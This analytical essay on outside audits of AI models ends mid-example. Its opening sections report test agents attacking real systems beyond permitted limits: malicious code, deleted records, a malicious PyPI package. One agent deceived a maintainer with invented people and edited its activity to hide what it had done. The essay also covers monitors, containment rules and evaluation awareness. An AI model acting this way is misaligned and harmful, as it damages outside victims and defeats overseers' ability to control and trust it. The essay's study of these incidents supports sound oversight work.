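In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that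 several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other actions must have come from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another company's agent had left in public.

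The agents did all this to finish their task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed without exceeding its permitted limits, but agents also exceeded them in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named several forbidden systems but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and concedes that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The test began on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

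On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the incident had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to track the test as it ran.

### A wrong setting at Irregular

The company Irregular tests AI models' hacking abilities for developers. Its test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and the models' prompts said so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the connection open and that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website. In some runs, agents that had trouble reaching the simulated target found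 the real site and attacked it.

An OpenAI model broke into that website and used credentials it found to operate the site. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 attacked the same site in four runs, and Anthropic later disclosed that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In a separate test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour after the upload.

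Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had caused three incidents. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

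Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of these incidents below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations and says they usually started only after hundreds of steps. Monitoring is hard because an agent in such a test is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary security software flags its permitted attacks along with the forbidden ones. This difficulty is a good reason for missing an attack in progress, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked beforehand whether the machines could reach the internet.

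Irregular has also been less open than its customers. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Meta's models reached the internet in Irregular's tests too, and that Irregular did not disclose the total number of incidents. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its first three incidents.

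Anthropic also revised its own account. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that Mythos 5 had found reasons to dismiss strong evidence that its targets were real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

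This complicates the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because here the claim to be in a test served as a reason for doing harm. In a later simulation of a flawed hacking test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, so auditors can't rely on better models to make a badly contained test safe.

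### Why trust wasn't enough

Vetting can establish that an auditor won't misuse a dangerous model, but that didn't help here because AISI and Irregular didn't intend to attack anyone. Developers could also examine how well an auditor secures its test environment, but even a well-secured environment may develop faults later. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that auditors record the configuration of every run, so that a developer can find out which runs a fault affected. With such a record, Anthropic might not have needed to run a search that missed an incident.

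Supporters of restricted interfaces can fairly say that a sealed environment would have prevented these attacks, and Anthropic believes this of its own four incidents. But people have to seal the environment and check that it stays sealed. At Irregular nobody noticed that the environment was open, and AISI had left its own open on purpose. Limiting the number of tests would not have helped much either, since AISI's incident took only 122 runs.

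Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate the danger. Simulations can partly replace that access. In September, AISI reported that, in simulations with no live targets, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, Anthropic is cautious about applying its own simulated results to the real world, because the models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

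The case for letting the law decide also gets some support, though not for the choice of auditor. AISI is part of the British government, and that didn't prevent what happened. A law that entitled auditors to model versions without safeguards would have to specify how auditors must contain them. It could also require auditors to report every incident, which would matter most where the victims haven't noticed the attack.

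### New rules for outside tests

On August 4, OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testing, including live monitoring, when to stop a test, and requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. It also promised to bring together national institutes, auditors and other developers to work on shared practices.

Anthropic went further. It had stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, and by August 31 it had resumed the external ones under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices:

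- The test runs in an isolated environment, by default without internet access, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment, under close human supervision.
- The auditor confirms that the task has a solution within the permitted bounds.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not attack. It gives limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access").
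- Software watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the software ends the run and alerts a person.

These rules are sensible, and each addresses a fault from the summer. The last one also strengthens the case for deeper access, because auditors can't monitor a model's reasoning unless the developer lets them see it. But Anthropic found that its monitors for reviewing reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat nothing as real. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's own tests.

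AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access controls, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most of its testing around October 1.

The nearest thing to a shared standard is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations, including auditors, that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends that they restrict an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any misconfiguration, and prepare for near misses as well as actual incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST,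 NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a plan for shutting agents down if a monitor fails, and should check every layer of containment before restarting.

In November, the Australian Signals Directorate gave similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) and warned against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's rule about wording is therefore worth following, but only alongside stronger barriers.

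The government documents are advice, but Anthropic can withhold a model from an auditor who won't accept its conditions. Those conditions also give the company a say in how auditors design their tests. An auditor who needs internet access to test an unreleased model now has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

### Who should host the test

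A developer could insist on running all such tests in its own contained environment. It could then apply its own monitors, stop a run immediately and keep the dangerous answers on its own machines. This would also avoid the kind of misunderstanding between two companies that Anthropic blames for its incidents.

But developers make mistakes too. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's isolated environments, which the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. When Anthropic checked its internal tests, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic also values outside partners because they bring more varied scenarios than it could build alone.

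The larger drawback is that the auditor becomes less independent. A developer that hosts and monitors every run sees the auditor's tasks, and it could also cut short an embarrassing test and call the interruption a safety measure.

A better arrangement would separate containment from the test. The developer or a government institute could provide the sealed network and the off switch, while the auditor supplied the tasks and kept the transcripts. The host would see that an agent had tried to get out, but not what the auditor had asked it to do. The monitoring software needs the permitted scope as an input, so the auditor would have to run it, or both sides could approve its code and run it inside an enclave. The auditor should also be free to publish a list of the runs the host stopped.

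This would take more time than many auditors get. Anthropic wants partners to let a model probe the test environment at length before the evaluation begins, while Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Unless developers allow more time, small auditors may have to use the developer's environment and accept its supervision.

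## How outsiders use census and medical data

Statistics agencies and health services had to decide how to give outsiders access to sensitive data long before AI developers did. They have promised to keep their records on millions of people secret, but economists and doctors can learn a great deal from those records. Advocates of audit interfaces borrow heavily from the solutions these institutions found. PySyft's mock data and remote code have a close counterpart in English health research, and the idea of limiting what answers may reveal comes from work on statistical databases.

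### The Five Safes

Many British institutions plan access with the Five Safes, a framework from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the country's main statistics agency. It grew out of a 2003 plan to let academics analyse confidential ONS records. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Regulatory guidance* presents it as a set of questions, which run roughly as follows:

- Safe people: do the researchers have the skills and training to use the data, and do they understand confidentiality?
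- Safe projects: is the study ethical, and does it benefit the public?
- Safe settings: where will the researchers work, and what prevents unauthorised use?
- Safe data: what has the holder removed that could identify someone?
- Safe outputs: could the results reveal anything about an individual?

HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework*, written for health research, describes these controls as adjustable rather than on-off. An agency can publish a coarse enough table without checking who reads it. If researchers need detailed records, the agency has to be stricter about who uses them, where they are used and which results are released. Supporters of restricted interfaces hope that strict controls on settings and outputs can make up for looser checks on people.

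### A sworn researcher in a locked room

An economist studying how small American firms recover from floods can apply to use the Census Bureau's confidential records on individual firms through the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a network of more than 30 secure sites.

A researcher's proposal to the Census Bureau has to name the records she needs and explain how the study will benefit the Bureau's own data programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) puts the expected wait for approval at 12 to 24 weeks, or longer if bodies such as state governments must also agree. She gives her fingerprints and goes through a background investigation. The Bureau may then grant her Special Sworn Status, though it can refuse anyone, however well qualified. This status exposes her to the same penalties as Bureau employees. According to the Census Bureau's *The Researcher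 Handbook* (2026), she could get five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for disclosing confidential information, and her duty of secrecy lasts for life.

At the centre, she works under security cameras at a terminal with no hard drive or internet connection. The records stay on servers in Maryland. She can explore them with her own code, but casual browsing is illegal, and staff log and monitor what she does. She can't take handwritten notes out, or discuss unreleased results outside a secure site, even with a colleague who has the same status.

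Before a researcher can publish a table, a disclosure officer and an administrator must both approve it. They check that each figure is based on enough firms and that a few large ones don't dominate it. Some of the thresholds are secret. She should allow at least six weeks for this review. The Census Bureau also keeps a running total of what her project has released, so she can't avoid a stricter review by splitting her results into several small requests.

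The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025, says that some researchers may work from a designated space at home. They must still start their first project at a centre, and an administrator inspects the home office by video at least once a year. Several agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, don't allow home access to their data.

*Restricted-Access Data in Economics* finds that publications using the Census Bureau's confidential data have more influence on science and policy, but that the data's users are mostly established researchers from prestigious institutions. The long wait these precautions cause may not be the only reason, but it probably deters honest people with little time or money.

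### Code that travels to the records

OpenSAFELY lets researchers study patient records held by England's general practitioners (GPs) without seeing any patient's record. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind it, says 3 million people opted out of research because they were alarmed by earlier plans to copy GP records into a central database. The institute also doubts that replacing names with codes protects patients well enough, because the remaining details often identify them.

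In 2026 the University of Dundee applied to compare warfarin with newer blood thinners in people with chronic kidney disease. An advisory group supported the application, according to *PAG minutes 11 August 2026* (2026). A researcher on a project of this kind goes through these steps:

1. NHS England, which controls the data, decides whether to approve the project, and the Bennett Institute decides whether to approve the researcher. Under OpenSAFELY's access agreement, a researcher with full access must complete a course in safe data use, and the researcher's institution could face unlimited liability for a breach.
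2. The researcher writes code and tests it on dummy records that software generates at random.
3. The researcher submits the code, which runs automatically on the real records inside the data centre where they already are. A public log shows who ran what and when.
4. The researcher views the resulting tables and graphs in a secure environment and asks to release the useful ones.
5. At least two trained people check that these can't identify a patient. They approve each file, ask for changes or reject it.
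6. NHS England reviews the finished paper before publication, mainly to check that it fits the purpose in the application.

The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most output checks take under 30 minutes and that researchers usually get an answer in less than a week.

| Step | US research data centre | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the project | Census Bureau and partner agencies | NHS England |
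| Approving the researcher | Background investigation and sworn status | Bennett Institute |
| Seeing individual records | Allowed for the approved project | Not allowed |
| Running the analysis | The researcher, on the Bureau's servers | Software |
| Checking results before release | Disclosure officer and administrator | At least two trained checkers |

Dailymotion read each program before it ran. With OpenSAFELY, people instead review the project beforehand and the results afterwards, and software handles the steps in between. This needs much less supervision, but a researcher who can't look at the records may miss an unusual entry that would reveal an error in the code.

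OpenSAFELY accepted only COVID-19 research until February 2026, when the Bennett Institute announced that the system would take other studies (*OpenSAFELY news*, 2026). Over 80% of GP practices had agreed to the wider service by January (OpenSAFELY, 2026). NHS England now charges each project team £25,000 a year for access.

### How harmless answers add up

Checkers have to consider results in combination because exact answers reveal more together than separately. Suppose a system will count the cases of an illness in any group of two or more people. Someone asks about Ann and Ben (one case), Ben and Cal (two cases), and Ann and Cal (one case). The asker can work out that Ben and Cal must both be ill and Ann is well, even though none of the questions was about a single person.

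In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in the answers don't protect people's records. An attacker who can ask enough questions about groups of their choice can work out nearly everyone's record if the errors stay well below the square root of the number of people. For a database of 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) repeats the informal version of this result: "overly accurate estimates of too many statistics completely destroys privacy".

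The Census Bureau tested this on its own publications. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics, many about single blocks. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used software to search for lists of residents that would produce exactly the numbers in 34 of the 180 sets of tables. One block in South Dakota can be solved by hand because the tables show a single resident, a white, non-Hispanic male aged 25 to 29. For a block of 16 people in Alabama, only one list fits the tables.

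The same is true of 70% of inhabited blocks, which are home to 97 million people. An attacker can therefore be certain of these people's sex, age group, race and ethnicity as they appear in the confidential file behind the tables. The Bureau had swapped some households between places to protect them, so the file didn't match the census exactly. But the Bureau's rules forbade releasing individual records with such precise locations.

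Reconstructed records have no names attached, and *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022 paper) doesn't count reconstruction alone as disclosure. The risk is that someone who already knows a neighbour's age, sex and address could use the records to infer the neighbour's race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues tested this on 3.4 million especially exposed people, whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. The inferences were right 95% of the time, whereas guessing the most common combination would always have been wrong.

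Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, disputed an earlier claim that the Bureau could identify 179 million people this way. He argued that a practically infinite number of lists fit the tables, so finding one proves little. Abowd and colleagues calculated how far the possible lists could differ. For the 97 million people, no alternative list exists, so the objection doesn't apply. For others, some doubt remains about race and ethnicity, but if ages are grouped, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records nationwide could be wrong.

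### Averaging away the noise

An automated system can protect people's privacy by adding random errors, or noise, to its answers, but the errors have to be large enough. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool, TableBuilder, lets people make their own tables from census data. It adds a little noise to each count and hides very small counts. If two questions cover exactly the same people, it adds the same noise to both, so nobody can remove the noise by asking again.

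Asghar and Kaafar found a way around this. Suppose someone wants the exact number of people in a suburb who are in their twenties, thirties or forties. They can ask how many are in their twenties and how many are in their thirties or forties, then add the two answers. They can then split the ages differently and add again. The true total stays the same, but the noise is new because each question covers different people.

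If the noise on each count is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, each sum of two answers has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 200 such sums reduces this to 2/√200, or about 0.14, so rounding the average to the nearest whole number almost always gives the exact total. The attacker uncovers a hidden count by finding the exact total for a larger group with and without the people in question, then subtracting the second total from the first.

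The researchers tested this attack on artificial data, using software that imitated TableBuilder. With 400 queries for each of 107 values, they recovered every count, including six that the software had hidden. With 100 queries per value, they still got 104 of the 107 counts right. They didn't attack the real census, for ethical reasons.

Asghar and Kaafar reported the flaw to the agency, which told them it planned to cap each user's queries, make users reapply when they ran out, monitor the logs and give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data. The plan therefore relied partly on knowing who the users were. The two researchers welcomed tighter access but doubted the caps, because even 100 queries could remove most of the noise. *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints* (2023) described TableBuilder as a service that still added noise and was available to researchers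 at approved institutions.

### A budget for answers

The safer repair is to add more noise as the number of questions grows. Differential privacy makes this precise by limiting how much any one person's record can change a published answer. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that are identical except that one includes an extra person. A method *M* of producing answers is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible answers:

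P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. The agency chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. One person's presence can make an answer at most about 1% more likely at ε = 0.01, but up to 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1.

One person can change a count by at most 1. To hide that change, the agency can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially. The noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε.

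Further answers about the same people reveal more, and their values of ε add up. The agency therefore sets a total, called a privacy budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agency wants to publish 100 counts, any of which might include the same person. If it divides the budget equally, each count gets 0.01:

standard deviation = √2 / 0.01 ≈ 141

For a count of 100,000, this is an error of about 0.14%, which hardly matters. But a count of 50 could easily come out as 190 or −90. If the agency had used the whole budget on one count, the standard deviation would have been only 1.4. The agency can add less noise if the 100 counts cover different towns and nobody appears in two of them, because each count can then use the full budget. Accepting a slightly weaker privacy guarantee also lets the noise grow with the square root of the number of counts instead of the number itself.

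Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset even if all users are dishonest and pool their answers. The agency can also publish how much noise it adds to its answers, so that researchers can account for it. But all users share a single privacy budget, and someone has to decide which questions to answer before it runs out.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and in April 2025 the Congressional Research Service described it as the Bureau's current method. Abowd and colleagues argue that the alternatives would have failed to protect people's privacy or made the figures too inaccurate for redrawing voting districts, the main use the law requires. Most of these researchers work or used to work for the Bureau, so they are defending their own agency's decision.

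The critics they cite include the population researchers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who argued that the reconstruction did no better than guessing. If that were right, the Bureau would have made its figures less accurate for little benefit. The lost accuracy would most affect people who study villages or small minorities, because the same amount of noise distorts a small count more than a large one.

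The Bureau has the stronger argument about 2010, since an attacker can prove from public tables alone that millions of reconstructed records are exact. But how much accuracy it should have given up in 2020 also depends on how much harm people would suffer if someone learned their race or age, and on how much others need exact figures for small places. Statisticians can calculate how each value of ε affects privacy and accuracy, but choosing one requires weighing that harm against that need.

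### What still needs a person's approval

Software has replaced vetting for coarse or deliberately blurred statistics. Anyone can read the 2020 census tables because the numbers themselves are blurred to protect privacy. Researchers who want to use detailed records are still vetted. OpenSAFELY is the best evidence of this, because it keeps researchers from seeing the records directly, as supporters of interfaces recommend, yet NHS England still decides whether to approve each project.

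Better software might take over some of the checking of results, but deciding whether a study is a proper use of patients' records would be much harder to automate. The 3 million people who opted out showed what can happen when the public isn't convinced that a use is proper. European law also leaves that decision to people for platform data, since regulators vet researchers under the Digital Services Act even when an interface delivers the data.

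Data holders were willing to share more through OpenSAFELY's restricted interface. It gives researchers access to GP data on a national scale, and the Bennett Institute says it has won the trust of the British Medical Association and privacy campaigners. Giving vetted researchers copies of the records would probably not have won that support.

OpenSAFELY also limits which analyses approved researchers may run. Its *Policies for Researchers* bar neural networks and large language models without exceptional permission. One reason is that, for some types of model, there is no recognised way to check how much a released model would reveal about the patients whose data trained it.

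## Where the comparison with personal data fails for models

Statistics agencies and health services built their safeguards to protect people. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues argue in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that much the same tools could protect models. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and at OpenMined. They think outside scrutiny of a model most resembles federated learning, in which many phones or hospitals help train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Beers and Toner write that OpenMined also supports joint analyses by the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy.

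The comparison with personal data works well for the software, because a server can run an approved program on a hidden file of weights just as it can on a hidden table of patients. The comparison works less well for deciding which answers are safe to release. In federated learning, a server can add up contributions from thousands of phones so that no phone's share stands out in the total. An audit of one model has only one contributor, so its result can't be hidden in a total this way.

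### When the secret is the answer

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) explains what differential privacy allows outsiders to learn. Its example is a study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and linked smoking to cancer. An insurer can use that finding to infer that a young chain smoker is at risk and charge more. The smoker may resent this, but the study didn't breach the smoker's privacy, because the smoker was born after it ended and wasn't in its data. Differential privacy hides what one person's record adds and leaves the general finding intact.

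An auditor also wants a general finding, but about a model, and the developer may want to hide that very finding. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, point out that differential privacy doesn't aim to protect facts about a whole dataset, even when they are trade secrets. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing*, give the example of a cloud company that shares performance records but doesn't want rivals to learn what mix of servers it owns. Hiding individual records doesn't hide the mix, because no single record contains it.

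A developer could try to extend differential privacy to cover the whole model. The usual rule compares two databases that differ by one person. The extended rule would compare any two models and require the interface to give nearly the same answers for both, which would make the interface almost useless to an auditor.

Suppose a test either raises an alarm or doesn't. Let α be the chance of a false alarm on a safe model, and *d* the chance of an alarm on a dangerous one. Under the rule, no result can be more than *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely for one model as for another. An alarm is one possible result, so:

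*d* ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × α

With ε = 1 and false alarms on 5% of safe models, the detection rate is at most 2.718 × 0.05, or 13.6%, so the auditor would miss at least 86 of every 100 dangerous models. Applying the same reasoning to the absence of an alarm gives a second limit, 1 − α ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × (1 − *d*). The table uses the stricter limit.

| ε | Highest possible detection rate with 5% false alarms |
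|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.05% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% |

The inequality is well known, and *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) derives it for pairs of databases. Applying it to pairs of whole models is an inference that the paper doesn't make.

A researcher who studies people can overcome the privacy limit with data from more people, which makes a shared pattern clearer while each person stays hidden. *The Test of Tests* (2023) shows that at ε = 1, with 5% false alarms, a private test needs at most five times as much data as an ordinary one to reach an 80% detection rate. Even at ε = 0.01, 52 times as much data is enough for 95%. But an auditor has only one model to test, and asking it more questions doesn't help because the limit covers all the answers together.

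Business statistics are a closer comparison for models than personal records are. In *A new threat to economic data*, the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, imagines a brewery owner working out a competitor's staff numbers from official figures. If a county has only two breweries, either owner can subtract their own staff from the published total. The Census Bureau therefore withholds such figures. A developer that applied this rule to audits would withhold every result about a single model.

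The Bureau now relies more on withholding figures than it did for the 2020 census. In 2026 a Commerce Department order banned adding noise to its statistics. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports that the Bureau interprets the ban as covering formally private methods, which include differential privacy. The order mainly leaves the Bureau to withhold figures or make them coarser, for example by rounding. APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data, says these are among the oldest and crudest methods. Audits can't use withholding, but coarsening suits them well because "pass" or "fail" is a very coarse answer.

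The developer could answer the objection by keeping the weights in an enclave and releasing only the verdict. A verdict that is right 95% of the time for both safe and dangerous models needs an ε of about 3, and one that is never wrong would need an infinite ε. Yet either verdict gives the auditor at most one bit of information about a model that may take up a terabyte. Under the stretched rule, this counts as a serious leak because the rule is meant to prevent anyone from telling a safe model from a dangerous one, while the purpose of the audit is to tell them apart.

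Researchers have also proposed rules that protect only a secret the owner has named. Lin and colleagues explain that hiding more can take unlimited noise, because it means making two datasets look alike when they may differ in many ways besides the secret. Their method sorts the sensitive quantity into bins, much as an auditor might report a risk as "low" or "high" instead of giving a score.

Specifying which secret to protect is less useful when the audit result is closely related to it. Zhang and colleagues note that a speech recognition model may leak the racial and gender mix of the people whose voices it was trained on. An auditor who measures the model's errors for each group could reveal part of that mix. The developer might call the mix a trade secret, but people whom the model misunderstands have good reason to want the audit result. Someone has to choose between these interests,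 because the mathematics only measures how much each choice would reveal.

### The developer holds the evidence

A statistics agency usually has little stake in what a researcher finds. If an economist concludes that floods ruin small firms, the Census Bureau loses nothing. An AI developer may lose sales or have to delay a release because of what an auditor finds, and it also controls the material the auditor sees. A study of GP records could embarrass NHS England, which approves such studies, but health researchers don't usually set out to investigate the body that holds the data.

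Bluemke and colleagues call part of this difficulty the "edit problem", in which whoever stores information can change it before passing it on. They propose that developers prove which model and which program produced a result. Several outside bodies could also share control, so that a sensitive model is available only when all of them agree. Bucknall and colleagues regard confirming the model version as one of the easier first steps.

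These proofs can show that nobody altered the material after the developer committed to it, but not that the developer supplied everything relevant. If a developer published a hash of each day's logs before anyone asked for an audit, an auditor could detect later changes or deletions. The hashes wouldn't help if engineers had never switched on logging for a risky internal system, which an auditor is more likely to learn from an employee.

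A law could give the logs, or even the model, to a custodian with no stake in the result. This would restore the main advantage of the census arrangement, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the model from. Bucknall and colleagues warn that badly drafted audit requirements could significantly weaken a model's security. The law would therefore have to set security standards for the custodian as well as give auditors their rights.

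### Records don't react to questions

A census answer, even a false one, stays the same once the agency has stored it, whoever studies it. A model produces a new answer each time it is asked, and it may behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

A model might give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 ordinary uses, but recognise nine out of ten test questions and always behave well on those. An auditor would then see about one failure in 10,000 questions. After 30,000 questions, the auditor would have seen about three failures, while the same number of ordinary uses would have produced about thirty. Asking more questions would reduce random error, as a larger sample does in a survey, but it would not correct this bias. Even with 3 million questions, the auditor's estimate would be about a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

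An enclave can keep the developer from seeing the test questions, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. But the model still has to read each question to answer it, and the wording may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Auditors could study past conversations with customers instead. Beers and Toner suggest that the simple method used at Dailymotion would work on any AI system's user logs, for instance to find out whether a chatbot gives toxic replies. Nobody was testing the model in those conversations, so it was much less likely to have changed its behavior for an evaluator. This is the best reply to the objection, at least for products already on sale. Auditors would still need direct tests for unreleased models, which have no customers, and for skilled attacks that ordinary users may never try.

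### Answers that are dangerous in themselves

Once an agency has protected the privacy of the people in a table, it can normally publish the table. But a model's answer can be dangerous even if it reveals nothing about any person or about the model. Instructions for growing a virus, for example, would be no safer to release if the model's weights were better protected.

Statistics can also hurt people. For example, smokers pay more for life insurance because statistics link smoking to cancer, but the public needs to know what causes cancer. The public gains nothing from a published recipe for a virus, and an auditor only needs to know whether the model can produce one.

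The comparison could still hold if the enclave graded the answers and released only the total, because the result would again be an ordinary statistic, such as "the model gave usable instructions in 12 of 200 attempts". This works only if a program can grade the answers reliably, and OpenAI's panel of biology experts had to read them. Grading inside the enclave also wouldn't stop an agent from attacking real computers during the test.

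Even the total can be risky to publish for a time. If an auditor announces that a named product helps with a particular virus, criminals learn which product to try. The auditor can reduce this risk by telling the developer first and publishing later, as security researchers do with software flaws.

### Searching without a plan

The Dundee team that applied to study warfarin knew which drugs it wanted to compare, but an auditor looking for failures that nobody has imagined can't write an application that specific.

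Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the difference with training data. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular work is in the dataset can ask that one question, and the answer may be enough to establish a copyright violation. But finding all the harmful material probably requires exploring the dataset, because auditors can't ask about things they haven't thought of.

Differential privacy does let researchers choose new questions based on earlier answers, as long as some of the privacy budget remains. Kifer and colleagues note that in the version used for the 2020 census, the running total of privacy loss stays valid even when questions are chosen this way.

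Under the stretched rule, however, an auditor testing a single model could not usefully improvise. If the auditor divided a budget of ε = 1 equally among 100 questions and didn't find the right question until the last attempt, that question could detect a dangerous model at most 5.05% of the time. An interface that released plain verdicts would avoid this limit, but the auditor would learn little from a series of passes about what to ask next.

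Auditors could also work on a substitute model, as OpenSAFELY's researchers do when they test their code on dummy records. Dummy records mainly need the right format, but a substitute model would need to share the real model's unknown faults, and nobody can build those in without knowing what they are. Practising on an open model can help an auditor develop a method, but it won't reveal what is wrong with the secret one.

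Statistics agencies face the same difficulty with researchers who need to explore the data. The US research data centres let these researchers look through individual records, but only after vetting and under supervision. On this point, the comparison with personal data supports vetting auditors and giving them deeper access.

### Customers outside the budget

An agency can keep a complete account of what it has published from its records, but a developer can't do the same for a model on sale because customers query it constantly. People copying Claude have reportedly collected many millions of its answers. A budget that covers only auditors therefore doesn't limit how much outsiders learn in total.

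Some researchers have adapted differential privacy to make models harder to copy. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) acknowledges that this wasn't its original purpose. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants whose income is above a secret cutoff. Someone copying the model can find the cutoff by sending applications with incomes just above and below it. "Boundary differential privacy" adds noise to the model's answers near the cutoff, which makes it harder to locate.

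*Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that copiers with many queries could still achieve an extraction rate close to 90% in experiments with this defence. One weakness is that a copier can repeat a question and average the answers. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026), which covers systems that predict costs and then choose the best option, proposes storing an altered answer and reusing it whenever the same set of options comes up. But the Australian census tool also repeated its noise, and researchers still averaged it away.

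Such a defence could also spoil an audit. A lender's bias may show up most clearly in borderline applications, where a small difference in treatment changes the decision. Noise near the line between approval and rejection would make the answers on those applications the least reliable. This is an inference about audits, because the papers on copying are about preventing theft.

Models also change much faster than personal records. A person's ethnicity stays the same for life, but a developer may replace its model within months and would then have to decide whether to give auditors a new budget. If the new version kept the old design, a new budget would give a dishonest auditor another chance to uncover that design. Without a new budget, an honest auditor might be unable to test what had changed. The developer could set one fixed budget for questions that might expose the design and a renewable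 one for questions about behaviour, but many questions would fit both categories.

As with query limits, the most sensible response is to save the budget for things customers can't buy. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that contracts could address the risk of an auditor using word probabilities to work out a model's design, and that software might detect the systematic queries this requires. A contract works only if the developer knows who signed it, so auditors would still need at least some vetting.

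### Where the comparison holds

The comparison works much better for user conversations, records of a model's use, and personal information in training data, because the auditor wants to learn about the whole group and the secrets are those of individuals. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a therapy app whose owner needs to check that the model follows quality guidelines without reading what patients told it.

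Consider a chatbot with 10 million users in a month. An auditor wants to know how many of them received at least one reply that encouraged self-harm. The true number is 2,000, and the query could run like this:

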